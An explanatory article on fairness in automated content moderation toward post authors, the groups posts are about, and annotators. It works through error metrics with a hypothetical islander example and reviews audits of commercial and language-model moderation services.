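# Fairness to authors, subjects and annotators in automated content moderation

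## Three parties to one moderation decision

Content moderation is how an online platform finds posts that break its rules and acts on them. Large platforms receive far more posts than people could read, so they first run each post through a moderation classifier, a program that scores it for abuse, toxicity or hate. The platform uses the score to decide whether to remove the post, limit its reach or send it to a person. "Toxicity" is the broadest of these terms and includes rudeness that would drive people out of a conversation. Hate speech demeans people for belonging to a group.

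Different classifier mistakes harm different people. The author, who wrote the post, suffers when the platform takes down something acceptable. The subject, the person or group the post addresses or describes (many papers say "target"), suffers when abuse stays up. Annotators label the example posts used to train or test the classifier. An annotator can spend the day reading abuse and still have no influence on the result because most colleagues disagreed. A platform can treat one of these parties well and another badly with the same classifier, so "fairness" needs a separate definition for each.

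### From a post to an action

In a hypothetical example, Ines, who grew up on an island and now lives on the mainland, posts, "Islanders: two hours late to everything, and they still want the good seats." Ines means it fondly, but a stranger cannot tell that Ines is an islander, and the platform's rules forbid demeaning people for where they come from.

To train a classifier, the platform's engineers first gather tens of thousands of posts, including Ines's. If they start from posts that users reported, most of their examples about islanders will come from quarrels, and a model can learn to treat the word "islanders" itself as a sign of abuse. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that the services frequently relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. They also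 cite a well-known research dataset in which a single author had written most of the racist tweets, so a model trained on it learned one person's habits. Skewed examples like these harm authors who merely mention islanders, and islanders presumably do that more than anyone.

Annotators then read each example and mark it abusive or acceptable, often with little context. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Sorry, I cannot do it for you", which people hear as neutral or abusive depending on the speaker's tone. Five annotators read Ines's post. Three mainlanders find it harmless, while two islanders, who have heard the line about lateness from employers, mark it abusive. Many projects want one label per post and take a majority vote, so the post enters the training data as acceptable. This benefits Ines, but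 the two islanders' judgments are discarded after they have done the work. If they were right, other islanders are harmed too, because the classifier will learn to let such remarks through.

Training adjusts the model until its scores match the labels as closely as possible, and one label among tens of thousands has little effect on the model. When Ines repeats the joke the next summer, the finished classifier scores it 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly because the training data included ugly posts that also contained the word "islanders".

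The platform flags a post when its score is above a threshold that somebody has chosen. It flags Ines's joke at a threshold of 0.5 but leaves it up at 0.7. Whoever chose the threshold may never have thought about islanders. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that vendors give their customers better guidance on setting thresholds. If the platform chose 0.5, the post either disappears or goes to a reviewer who reads it among far worse posts, and Ines may or may not manage to appeal.

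By the majority's label, the platform made a mistake and wronged Ines. By the label of the two islander annotators, the flag was right and leaving the post up would have been the mistake. The post and its score are the same in both cases, so any count of errors against authors or subjects depends on a decision about which annotators to believe.

### What each party stands to lose

The typical harm to authors is a false alarm, in which the platform flags an acceptable post. Hartmann and colleagues review work on disabled users who responded to wrongful removals by censoring themselves or leaving, and they describe misreading African American English as a way of shutting its speakers out of public discussion. They also point out that false alarms can remove counter-speech, replies that oppose hatred and often quote it.

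Misses, the abusive posts that the platform fails to flag, expose subjects to abuse. Repeated misses against one group lead its members to believe that the rules do not protect them, and some leave the platform. False alarms can also harm subjects, since they write posts too. In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, every service missed hate that used coded language without slurs, especially against LGBTQIA+ people, while over-flagging reclaimed slurs and ordinary content about some of the same groups.

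Annotators face two harms. The first is that a majority vote can discard their judgement. *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) treats this as a loss of information as well as a slight, because when disagreement follows group lines, the vote systematically discards the minority's view. The second is exposure to disturbing content. Hartmann and colleagues report severe mental health problems among outsourced moderators, some of whom earn as little as 1.80 US dollars an hour. Moderators who rule on live posts are strictly reviewers, not annotators, but they become annotators as well when a platform trains its next classifier on their decisions.

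One person can be author, subject and annotator. Ines wrote the post and, as an islander, belongs to the group it is about. If Ines also labels posts for money, the dataset may contain Ines's label for somebody else's joke about islanders. Readers and the platform have interests too. Readers see what the platform leaves up, and the platform pays for moderation and answers to advertisers and regulators.

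### Counting the errors

Most fairness measures in this field are calculated from one small table. Suppose an auditor collects 1,000 posts about islanders, settles on a label for each, and compares the labels with the classifier's decisions.

| Posts about islanders | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 90 | 60 (misses) | 150 |
| Acceptable | 85 (false alarms) | 765 | 850 |

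The base rate is the share of the group's posts that carry the positive label, here "abusive". It is 150 of 1,000, or 15%. Recall is the share of abusive posts that the classifier flags, 90 of 150, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable posts that it flags, 85 of 850, or 10%. Accuracy is the share of all posts that it classifies correctly, 90 plus 765 of 1,000, or 85.5%.

Raising the threshold moves both abusive and acceptable posts out of the "flagged" column. Suppose 30 abusive posts and 50 acceptable ones move. Fifty authors get their acceptable posts back, accuracy rises to 87.5%, and recall falls to 40%. A team that tracked only accuracy would record an improvement, even though the system now flags a third fewer abusive posts and subjects are less protected.

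The auditor needs a second group to assess fairness, such as 1,000 posts about mainlanders, 50 of them abusive. At the original threshold, the classifier flags 40 of the abusive posts and 95 of the 950 acceptable ones. Recall is 80%, the false-alarm rate is again 10%, and accuracy is 89.5%. Three standard fairness conditions apply to the comparison.

- Equal opportunity asks that recall be the same for all groups. The equal opportunity gap is the recall of the best-served group minus that of the worst-served, here 80 − 60 = 20 percentage points. Put the other way round, an abusive post about islanders is twice as likely to escape as one about mainlanders.
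- Equalized odds is stricter. As Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, define it, recall and the false-alarm rate must each be equal across groups. The false-alarm rates agree here and recall does not, so the classifier fails.
- Accuracy parity asks that the share of correct decisions be the same for all groups. It fails too, by four points.

All three can mislead. A classifier that flags nothing has zero recall for both groups, so it satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds perfectly while protecting nobody. Its accuracy would be 85% on posts about islanders and 95% on posts about mainlanders, entirely because the base rates differ. *Same Same, But Different* (Gupta, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested four models on online comments about men and women, of which about 15% were toxic. All four were about 86% accurate, hardly better than calling every comment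 harmless. One had an equal opportunity gap of only 1.4 points, because it caught just 4.2% of the toxic comments about men and 2.8% of those about women. A gap is therefore informative only alongside the recall figures for both groups.

The example grouped posts by subject. To assess fairness to authors, the auditor has to regroup the posts by who wrote them, and would then look mainly at the false-alarm rate, since authors fear wrongful flags. Fairness to annotators depends on how posts are labelled, which the cells do not show. The labels decide which row a post belongs to, so relabelling by the two islanders' standard would change every rate above. When base rates differ, a platform cannot always meet all the conditions together.

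### How platforms moderate now

Platforms still use the kind of pipeline that Ines's post went through, in which a classifier learns from labels, but they now also use large language models at several points in it. Kath and colleagues divide the process into labelling, detection, review with appeals, and auditing, and find language models in use at every stage. In detection, small, fast classifiers usually check every post, and the platform sends only the unclear cases, such as sarcasm or remarks that depend on cultural knowledge, to a language model, which is too slow and expensive to run on everything. Human reviewers decide the cases that remain in doubt, sometimes using a model's summary of the evidence.

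The larger change for annotators is that a language model can apply a written policy directly. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a downloadable model that does this using the platform's own definitions and thresholds. A platform can then change a rule without collecting new labels. Influence over the outcome passes from the annotators to whoever writes the policy, and the two islanders who objected to Ines's joke would have no vote. People still have to label posts to check the model's decisions.

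Such checks have found weaknesses. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared models that received a platform's policy with models that received examples of its past decisions, using material from the social network Bluesky. A specialised safety model did poorly as supplied, and giving it the full policy did not close the gap. The project's human annotators also reviewed posts that resembled ones Bluesky had already moderated, and judged nearly 35% of them to be unsafe posts that the platform had missed. This is not Bluesky's overall miss rate, because the sample was drawn from posts similar to known violations, but it does suggest that many subjects went unprotected. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues more generally that people must stay involved in moderation because language shifts with context and time, while a model can only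 draw on the past.

Meta has publicly gone furthest in shifting moderation from people to AI. Its platforms long combined automated detection with paid moderators from firms such as Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that more advanced AI would take over much of its enforcement, including repetitive reviews of graphic content, and that it would rely less on outside vendors. People would still make the highest-risk decisions, including those on appeals against disabled accounts. Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which draws on the Financial Times, reports that language models had already replaced half of all human review requests, and that Meta planned for them to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for some kinds of content by the end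 of 2026. This reduces the workers' exposure to gore, but many of them will presumably lose their jobs.

Whether authors have gained is disputed. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that Meta employees told the Guardian in November that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and wrongly take down posts. The employees also said that users find it harder than before to get a mistake fixed. Meta answered that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, since Meta's figures are averages and cannot show which authors or subjects bear the remaining mistakes.

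Meanwhile, outsiders will lose access to Google's Perspective API, a toxicity scorer that many academic studies use as a benchmark. The service ends on 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

### Where the three-party view comes from

Research on classifiers mostly began with one affected person per decision, such as a loan applicant. The idea that a single decision can be unfair to several parties at once developed in the study of recommender systems, the programs that suggest products, jobs or films. Burke (2017), in *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation*, distinguished the consumers who receive recommendations, the providers whose goods or jobs the system recommends, and the platform that runs it. A job site might owe men and women with similar qualifications recommendations for jobs with similar salaries. It might also owe minority-owned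 businesses the same access to strong candidates as white-owned ones. Burke called fairness to more than one side multisided fairness. A footnote adds that on a dating site consumers and providers are the same individuals, much as Ines can be author, subject and annotator.

Burke's providers are passive because they have to wait for a suitable user. The subject of a post is more passive still, and may not even have an account. *Multi-stakeholder Recommendation and its Connection to Multi-sided Fairness* (2019), which Burke co-wrote, later made room for such people by adding a class of systems with "side stakeholders" beyond those who receive and provide. By the time Anthis and colleagues summarised the field, the usual list was consumers, subjects and producers of content. In moderation, these are readers, subjects and authors, so the list omits annotators.

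The comparison with recommender systems is also loose because a recommender is usually fair to providers when it gives them a due share of attention, whereas an author wants the platform not to punish an acceptable post. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) observes that each party may want the best outcome for itself rather than fairness as such, and that the system's creators usually impose fairness as a constraint, for their own reasons or because a regulator wants it.

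In work on moderation, the three parties appear together in a short passage near the end of the 2023 paper by Gupta and colleagues. Their model, which learns toxicity against each group of subjects in a separate branch, covered only subjects. They named the author and the annotator as the other stakeholders, cited evidence that classifiers wrongly flag posts in African American English and that annotators' backgrounds matter, and called modelling those parties a natural extension. Three of the four researchers modelled annotators jointly with subjects in the 2026 paper, which leaves authors, the last side of what it calls a "stakeholder triad", to future work.

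## Measuring fairness to the people a post is about

To find out how a classifier treats subjects, an auditor identifies which group each post is about, then compares the classifier's errors across groups. Most published work concerns the comparison, but identifying the group needs as much care. If nobody recognises that a post is about islanders, for example, it is left out of the figures for islanders.

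### Finding out whom a post is about

People are the obvious source of subject labels, but they overlook things. Ten annotators for a large toxicity dataset from Google's Jigsaw unit read a comment about gender dysphoria, the distress that many transgender people experience, and none of them marked it as concerning LGBT people. In *Supporting Online Toxicity Detection with Knowledge Graphs*, Reyero Lobo, Daga and Alani (2022) searched about 19,000 comments from that dataset that had no gender or sexual-orientation label, using a specialist vocabulary of more than 14,000 concepts. They found 575 comments, or 3%, that seemed to mention those groups. One contained "pansy", a slur against gay men, and another "hon", a slur against trans people, and no annotator had connected either comment with the group. The search also made mistakes, such as picking out one comment only because it contained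 the word "serve", so the 3% is a rough figure.

Part of the loss comes from a counting rule. Reyero Lobo and colleagues assigned a comment to a group only if at least half of the comment's annotators had done so. Four out of ten annotators noticed that a comment on traditional Catholics was also about gay people, so it was not counted as being about gay people. People who know how others talk about a group can be outvoted on whom a post concerns, as the two islanders were on Ines's joke.

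These omissions tend to inflate the classifier's measured recall. Suppose 100 abusive posts are about islanders, of which 60 name them and 40 only hint at them. The classifier flags 54 of the posts that name islanders and 10 of the hints, so its recall is 64%. If the subject labels cover all 60 posts that name islanders but only eight of the hints, and the classifier flagged two of those eight, the audit will report a recall of 56 out of 68, or 82%. The labels and the classifier largely miss the same posts, because both the subject and the abuse are easier to identify when a post names the group.

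### Detecting several subjects at once

A platform that wants to audit live traffic cannot pay people to label every post, so it needs a program that detects which groups each post is about. Older detectors chose one group per post, but an ordinary sentence can be about several. For example, a remark that employers disadvantage everyone who is not white is about half a dozen groups, even though it is not abusive.

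Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion*, built a detector that can label a post as being about any number of groups. A pretrained language model turns the post into a list of numbers, and a few further layers use the list to estimate, for each group, the probability that the post concerns it. The detector assigns the post to every group whose probability is above 0.5.

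The difficulty is that some groups come up far less often than others. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, a collection of posts from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, about 22,000 posts concern Black people and about 2,000 concern Native Americans. Training that simply minimises total error does well on the common groups and poorly on the rare ones. Gupta and colleagues therefore add a penalty for unevenness to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

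GAP = E_all + λ × Σ (E_j − E_k)²

Here E_j is the detector's error on group j, weighted so that posts about the group and posts not about it count equally. E_all is the sum of these errors over all groups. The sum on the right runs over every pair of groups. The engineers choose λ, which sets the size of the penalty for unevenness.

If a detector has errors of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 on three groups, its total error is 0.60. The squared differences between pairs are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.04, so with λ = 1 the loss is 0.66. A detector with an error of 0.22 on every group has no penalty and the same loss. With any larger λ, the second detector has the lower loss, even though its total error is higher.

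Gupta and colleagues compare pairs of groups instead of measuring each group's distance from the average, because they worry that an average can hide a gap between two groups. With squared differences, the two measures differ only by a constant factor, since the sum over pairs always equals the number of groups times the sum of squared distances from the average (here, 3 × 0.02 = 0.06). They do report a practical gain in speed, because a graphics processor can work on all the pairs at once. The time per pass through the data stayed nearly flat between 2 and 30 groups.

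They scored the detector by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of posts about a group that it finds and the share of other posts that it correctly leaves out. A detector that never answered "Native American" would score only 50% for that group. The table gives the results on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Group the post is about | Ordinary training | GAP loss |
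|---|---|---|
| Black | 86.9 | 83.9 |
| Middle Eastern | 84.9 | 83.4 |
| Latinx | 81.1 | 83.5 |
| Asian | 80.3 | 83.2 |
| White | 75.0 | 82.6 |
| Pacific Islander | 67.9 | 78.3 |
| Native American | 65.0 | 79.0 |
| Average | 77.3 | 82.0 |
| Best minus worst | 21.9 | 5.5 |

The gap narrowed mostly because the worst score rose by more than 13 points, while the best fell by three. A competing method that tries to equalize only the miss rates left a gap of 11.4.

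On HateXplain, a dataset of posts from Twitter and the social network Gab, the gap between the best-detected and worst-detected groups fell from 10.96 points to 5.19, while average balanced accuracy stayed at about 74.7%. Roughly three quarters of the narrowing came from doing worse on the best-detected group, Asian people, for whom accuracy dropped from 81.8% to 77.5%. Accuracy for the worst-detected group, Hispanic people, rose only from 70.8% to 72.3%. Whether this counts as progress depends on whether one cares about the gap or about the worst-detected group.

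Gupta and colleagues aim for accuracy parity because they regard the two kinds of detection error as equally bad. In their view, mistaking a post about Latinx people for one about Black people is no better than the reverse. (They also prove that accuracy parity and equalized odds cannot generally both hold when base rates differ.) An auditor may consider missing a subject worse than detecting one wrongly, because an undetected subject drops out of the audit. The detector still misses many subjects, with an average recall of 68% across the seven groups. The study does not test whether better detection leads to fairer decisions about toxicity.

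### Comparing errors across groups

Once the posts are sorted, the auditor compares recall and the false-alarm rate on harmless mentions across groups. Both are needed because misses leave a group exposed to abuse, while many false alarms make it hard for people to talk about the group at all. For example, a classifier that flags most posts containing "islander" also takes down ferry timetable discussions, the islanders' own support group and news reports about discrimination on the mainland.

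Researchers call the second problem identity-term bias, because the classifier reacts to the name of the group. Lucas Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw introduced a standard test for it in 2018. They filled sentence templates such as "Being ___ is great" with the names of many groups and compared the classifier's error rates across groups. Half of the sentences were toxic and half were not. They summarized the results with two measures, the false positive equality difference and the false negative equality difference. Each measure adds up the absolute differences between each group's error rate and the overall rate.

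The figures for islanders and mainlanders in the previous section show how such a summary can mislead. The classifier missed 60 of 150 abusive posts about islanders (40%) and 10 of 50 about mainlanders (20%), or 70 of 200 overall (35%). The islanders' rate is five points from the overall rate and the mainlanders' is fifteen, so the badly served group looks closer to normal. This happens because there are more abusive posts about islanders, which pulls the overall rate towards theirs. The sum of the two gaps, 20 points, also doesn't show which group is worse off.

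All these rates depend on the threshold, and platforms choose different ones. AUC avoids this problem by measuring the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen abusive post scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so 100% is perfect ordering and 50% is no better than chance. In 2019, Daniel Borkan, with Dixon and others, proposed calculating it three times for each group, with different posts each time. Suppose a classifier gives eight posts these scores.

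| | Abusive posts | Acceptable posts |
|---|---|---|
| About islanders | 0.90, 0.70 | 0.60, 0.50 |
| About anyone else | 0.80, 0.55 | 0.30, 0.10 |

- Subgroup AUC uses only the posts about islanders. Both abusive posts outscore both acceptable ones, so it is 100%.
- BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares abusive posts about anyone else with acceptable posts about islanders. The abusive post at 0.55 scores below the harmless islander post at 0.60, so three of the four pairs are in the right order and the figure is 75%. A low value warns of false alarms on harmless mentions.
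- BNSP AUC ("background negative, subgroup positive") compares acceptable posts about anyone else with abusive posts about islanders. It is 100% here. It would fall if veiled abuse of islanders scored lower than harmless posts about other people, which warns of misses.

The classifier ranks posts about islanders perfectly but is still unfair to islanders, because it scores all posts about them too high. Any threshold low enough to catch the abusive post about someone else at 0.55 also flags the harmless post about islanders at 0.60. Subgroup AUC cannot detect this shift because it only compares posts about islanders with each other.

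### Five commercial services, tested in 2024

Hartmann and colleagues applied the broader measures to services that platforms buy: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective API. Outsiders can send these services a text and read the score, but cannot see the model or its training data. The four datasets they chose differ in style. Civil Comments has long comments with open abuse, and HateXplain has short, explicit posts. The Social Bias Inference Corpus concentrates on implied stereotypes, and ToxiGen consists of hate without slurs, partly machine-written. They selected equal numbers of hateful and acceptable posts and tracked eight groups across the datasets.

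No service did well on everything. On Civil Comments, Amazon wrongly flagged 7.5% of acceptable comments and missed 8.1% of hateful ones, while Google missed only 1.8% but wrongly flagged 58.4%. On ToxiGen, the problem was missed hate speech. Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful sentences, Microsoft 63.9% and Amazon 51.9%. The paper gives OpenAI's miss rate there as 33.2%, which would be by far the best, but that figure does not fit OpenAI's reported accuracy of 70.3%. On an evenly split dataset, that accuracy and a false-alarm rate of 5.6% imply a miss rate of about 54%.

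Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen was nevertheless 82.9%, so it usually scored hateful sentences above harmless ones. But its scores for veiled hate were too low to cross the audit's threshold. A customer could recover some of the lost recall by lowering the threshold, though this would cause more false alarms.

To compare groups, Hartmann and colleagues used "pinned" AUC, an older measure by Dixon's team. It is calculated on a set of posts, half about the group and half drawn at random from the whole dataset. Pinned AUC mixes the three comparisons that Borkan and colleagues later separated, so a low value indicates a problem but not which kind. The table shows the groups with the lowest and highest values for each service on two of the datasets.

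| Service | Civil Comments, lowest | Civil Comments, highest | ToxiGen, lowest | ToxiGen, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | LGBTQIA+, 85% | Disabled, 96% | Black, 68% | Female, 86% |
| Google | Disabled, 45% | Latinx, 73% | Disabled, 41% | Female, 76% |
| Microsoft | Black, 58% | Female, 73% | LGBTQIA+, 49% | Female, 71% |
| OpenAI | LGBTQIA+, 72% | Latinx, 87% | Female, 82% | Disabled, 93% |
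| Perspective | LGBTQIA+, 86% | Latinx, 98% | Latinx, 72% | Female, 90% |

The worst-served group changes with the service, and for some services with the dataset. On ToxiGen, women were the best-served group for four services and the worst-served for OpenAI. Posts about LGBTQIA+ people had the lowest average across services on both of these datasets, but the highest on HateXplain. According to the paper's summary, services moderated posts about women most accurately and posts about Black people next. The claim about women broadly holds, but on Civil Comments, posts about Black people are near the bottom for four of the five services. A platform would learn little from a general ranking of groups, so it has to test the service it uses on text like its own.

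Several of Google's values are below 50%, which is worse than guessing, including 31% for Jewish people on HateXplain. ToxiGen contains 200 hateful and 200 harmless sentences about Jewish people, and Google flagged 385 of the 400. It therefore flagged more than 90% of the hateful sentences, but also more than 90% of the harmless ones. Someone auditing only recall would have concluded that the group was well protected.

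The team also tested the effect of a group's name by changing only that word in a sentence. Averaged over the five services, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 for toxicity and "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36. Across 25,738 template pairs and 9,190 pairs made from real posts, the names of most minorities raised the score, and terms for LGBTQIA+ people did so for every service. The size of the increase depended on the word, averaging 0.24 for "gay" and 0.05 for "LGBTQ+". The names of Latinx and Asian people often lowered the score compared with "white". Hartmann and colleagues suspect that training data contain too little hate against these two groups, which would also explain why abuse of them tended to go undetected.

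Swapping words works only if the two sentences mean the same thing apart from the group. Some of the pairs match only loosely, such as "arabic" and "christian", which the team treated as counterparts. An insult can also stop making sense when its target changes. The team therefore trusted the harmless sentences more.

Two of the researchers read about 2,000 of the errors on HateXplain and ToxiGen. Neutral sentences that merely named a group made up 27% of Microsoft's false alarms and 6% of Perspective's, with the other services in between. Among misses, veiled hate was the largest or second-largest category for every service. The researchers also disagreed with some of the datasets' labels. They judged between 7% and 12% of the supposed misses not to be hateful, and were unsure about a further 12% to 18%. So an appreciable part of the error an audit counts is disagreement about labels. The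 audit had already left out many such disagreements by keeping only posts on which the annotators agreed, so it would not have included a joke like Ines's.

The even split between hateful and acceptable posts also makes the services look more usable than they would be in practice. Suppose one post in a hundred is hateful, and Amazon's error rates on Civil Comments carry over. Out of 10,000 posts, it would correctly flag 92 and wrongly flag 742. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports the same difficulty with tweets, finding that full automation would either remove large amounts of acceptable material or miss a substantial share of the hate in every language it covers. Among the 0.5% of tweets that scored highest for hate, 38% on average were merely offensive, containing profanity or aggression not aimed at a protected group. A good subject detector might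 help to separate these. The study also found that, at reported staffing levels, human moderators meaningfully reduced exposure to hate in English, French and German but made almost no difference in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese, so a group's protection also depends on the language of the abuse.

Hartmann and colleagues ran their queries between March and August 2024. OpenAI now offers a newer moderation model, and Perspective API is about to close. The figures above are therefore more useful for showing how such services fail than for judging the services available now.

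### Training a classifier to ignore the subject

If a classifier relies too heavily on the name of the group, one remedy is to remove that information. Chen, Risius and colleagues (2024) developed GetFair to do this in *Hate Speech Detection with Generalizable Target-aware Fairness*. Earlier remedies worked only for groups that engineers had listed during training, but new groups come under attack all the time, so GetFair is meant to work for unlisted groups too.

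GetFair passes a language model's numerical representation of a post through a filter meant to remove information about which group the post is about. A separate network, the discriminator, is trained to predict the group from the filtered version. Training alternates between improving the discriminator and adjusting the filter to make its predictions less accurate, while the classifier learns to recognise hate from the filtered version in the second step. Each group needs its own filter. Instead of storing these filters, GetFair uses another network to generate each one on demand from a standard word embedding (a fixed list of numbers for each word) of the group's name. A group absent from the training data therefore gets a filter similar to those of groups with related names.

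Chen and colleagues tested GetFair on groups they had held out of its training data. On Jigsaw's data, with Muslims and white people held out, it classified 73.7% of posts correctly, and the groups' error rates differed from the overall rate by an average of 0.3 percentage points for false alarms and 0.9 for misses. With women and Black people held out, accuracy was 77.8%, but the average difference for misses was 5.7 points. Of the five competing methods, one had a slightly better combined fairness score than GetFair in one test on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, but its accuracy there was 50.5%, about what tossing a coin would achieve.

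One objection in principle to filtering out subject information is that a classifier may need it. Gupta and colleagues want to detect subjects because the same words can be harmless about one group and demeaning about another. For example, "They still want the good seats" has a history when somebody says it of islanders, and a classifier that lacks information about the subject cannot take that history into account. When Chen and colleagues removed the part of GetFair that keeps filters for related groups similar, fairness got worse on both datasets, but detection improved a little on one. They suggest that leaked subject information helped. Filtering seems better suited to crude cases, where the classifier reacts to a name alone, than to veiled abuse that makes sense only if one knows the group. The method also requires a post's subject to be identified before a filter can be chosen, and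 Chen and colleagues used human labels for this.

### Language models and the same sentence about seven groups

A more controlled way to compare groups is to give the classifier the same sentence about each of them. The best-known set of such sentences is HateCheck, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2021. It has 3,728 short test cases in 29 functional tests, each of which checks one ability, such as recognising hate despite odd spelling. Many are contrast cases, harmless sentences that closely resemble hateful ones. "I hate islanders" might be paired with "Nobody should say 'I hate islanders'", and a classifier that only looks for certain words would flag both. The trained classifiers the team tested misclassified abuse of women about twice as often as abuse of other groups.

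Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, repeated the exercise in September 2026 with four inexpensive language models from Chinese companies, asking each for a verdict and a reason. They used the 421 HateCheck templates that are identical, apart from the group named, for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. For each template and group, they scored the verdict 1 if wrong and 0 if right, subtracted the average score for the other six groups, and averaged the results over all templates. If a model misses the sentence about women but catches the other six, that template scores 1 for women. Because every group has the same sentences, the differences cannot come from some groups having harder ones.

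All four models did well overall, with balanced accuracy between 95.3% and 96.6%. But Tencent's Hy4 Preview missed hate about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same hate about others, and DeepSeek Flash missed it 4.4 points more often. GLM's gap was 1.6 points, and MiniMax missed almost no hate about women. Hy4's stated reasons also differed, labeling "I really can't stand women like you" a personal dislike but the same sentence about trans people an attack on a group. This contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the version about women.

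Wang and Song conclude that the models apply a different idea of hate speech when the target is a woman. This might be excusable in some of the milder cases, because the sentences may not be equivalent. Half of humanity are women, and "women like you" is often part of a quarrel with one person, so it is perhaps less of a statement about the group. That explanation is harder to accept for a threat to murder "that woman", which GLM dismissed as hyperbole aimed at an individual although it classed the same threat against a trans person as hateful.

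Writing a better policy did not solve the problem. When Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, the gap for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition does not mention immigration status, and with it Hy4 missed more hate against immigrants, whose gap grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Platforms that give a model a written policy should probably test it on each group the policy lists and each group it leaves out.

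False alarms followed a different pattern. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% for any other group, but the excess shrank to 3.6 points on identical templates, which isolate the effect of the group's name. Eight of the 13 false alarms involved reclaimed slurs, which members of a group have taken back for use among themselves, and HateCheck includes such sentences only for some groups. Wang and Song treat the raw disparity largely as an effect of how the benchmark was put together. The raw disparity still matters for an audit of subjects because it is closer to what people experience: real posts about Black people contain reclaimed slurs, and real posts about some other groups do not.

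*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) examined this kind of false alarm in nine systems, using 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs against Black people, gay people and women. At least five annotators from the relevant community had judged each post. The systems were OpenAI's newer Omni-Moderation, three other models built for moderation, four general language models and Perspective. Agreement with the annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. It was lowest for the slur against Black people, where nearly every system did worse than chance. WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, though its makers designed it to screen requests to chatbots, not free-standing posts.

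Explaining reclaimed language in the prompt helped some systems and hurt others. ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, became less likely to flag reclaimed uses, by 0.13 on average, but also hostile ones, by 0.06. Most of the models in this test date from 2024, and stronger ones may interpret the posts better. But a classifier that sees only the text would still not know who wrote it, whereas the annotators were asked to suppose that the author belonged to the group.

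## Measuring fairness to the people who write posts

To find out how a classifier treats authors, an auditor compares how often it wrongly flags acceptable posts by different groups. The posts do not have to mention any group. An islander's complaint about a late bus can be removed because of a spelling or phrase that mainlanders seldom use, if annotators marked most of the training posts containing it as abusive.

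### Comparing false alarms

The auditor collects posts from each group of authors, has people label them, sets the abusive ones aside and runs the classifier on the rest at the platform's threshold. Suppose it flags 80 of 500 acceptable posts by islanders and 200 of 2,000 by mainlanders. The false-alarm rates are 16% and 10%, so an islander's acceptable post is 1.6 times as likely to be flagged as a mainlander's.

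Labelling thousands of posts is expensive, so several well-known studies instead compare the share of each group's posts that the classifier flags. This is weaker evidence of bias, because a higher share could also mean that the group writes more abuse. Researchers usually assume that it does not, which is reasonable for a group as broad as the speakers of a dialect but could still be wrong.

Small samples produce gaps between groups by chance. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, simulated a classifier with the same 10% error rate for each of ten groups. The highest and lowest measured error rates differed by an average of 9.2 percentage points with 100 posts per group and 4.6 points with 400. They estimate that an auditor needs about 200 posts per group for an 80% chance of detecting a group whose error rate is 10 points higher than the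 others', and about 800 if the difference is 5 points. When the audit measures false alarms, only acceptable posts count toward these numbers.

### Working out who wrote a post

Few platforms record their users' race or dialect, and most outside researchers have only the text. Researchers can ask survey volunteers for their race and account name, but such samples are small. Most studies therefore infer the author's group from language, and for Black Americans they nearly all use the same tool.

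In *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) built a statistical model to find African-American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. "I be tripping", for example, describes a habit. They took 59.2 million tweets from 2013 that carried a location and used the US census to look up the racial make-up of each tweet's neighbourhood, an area of 600 to 3,000 people. The model learned a separate vocabulary for each of four census categories. It uses the make-up of a person's neighbourhood as a rough starting estimate of how they write, then adjusts that estimate for each message based on its words. Researchers typically count a tweet or a user as AAE when the model assigns at least 80% of the language to the vocabulary of Black neighbourhoods.

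The tool finds the dialect. The spelling "sholl" for "sure" was about 1,800 times as likely in that vocabulary as in the others, and constructions like "I be tripping" were 12 times as common in the tweets it selected as in the white-aligned ones. But Blodgett and colleagues warn that not all African Americans speak AAE and not all AAE speakers are African American. The same method would probably mistake Ines for a mainlander because she posts from the mainland.

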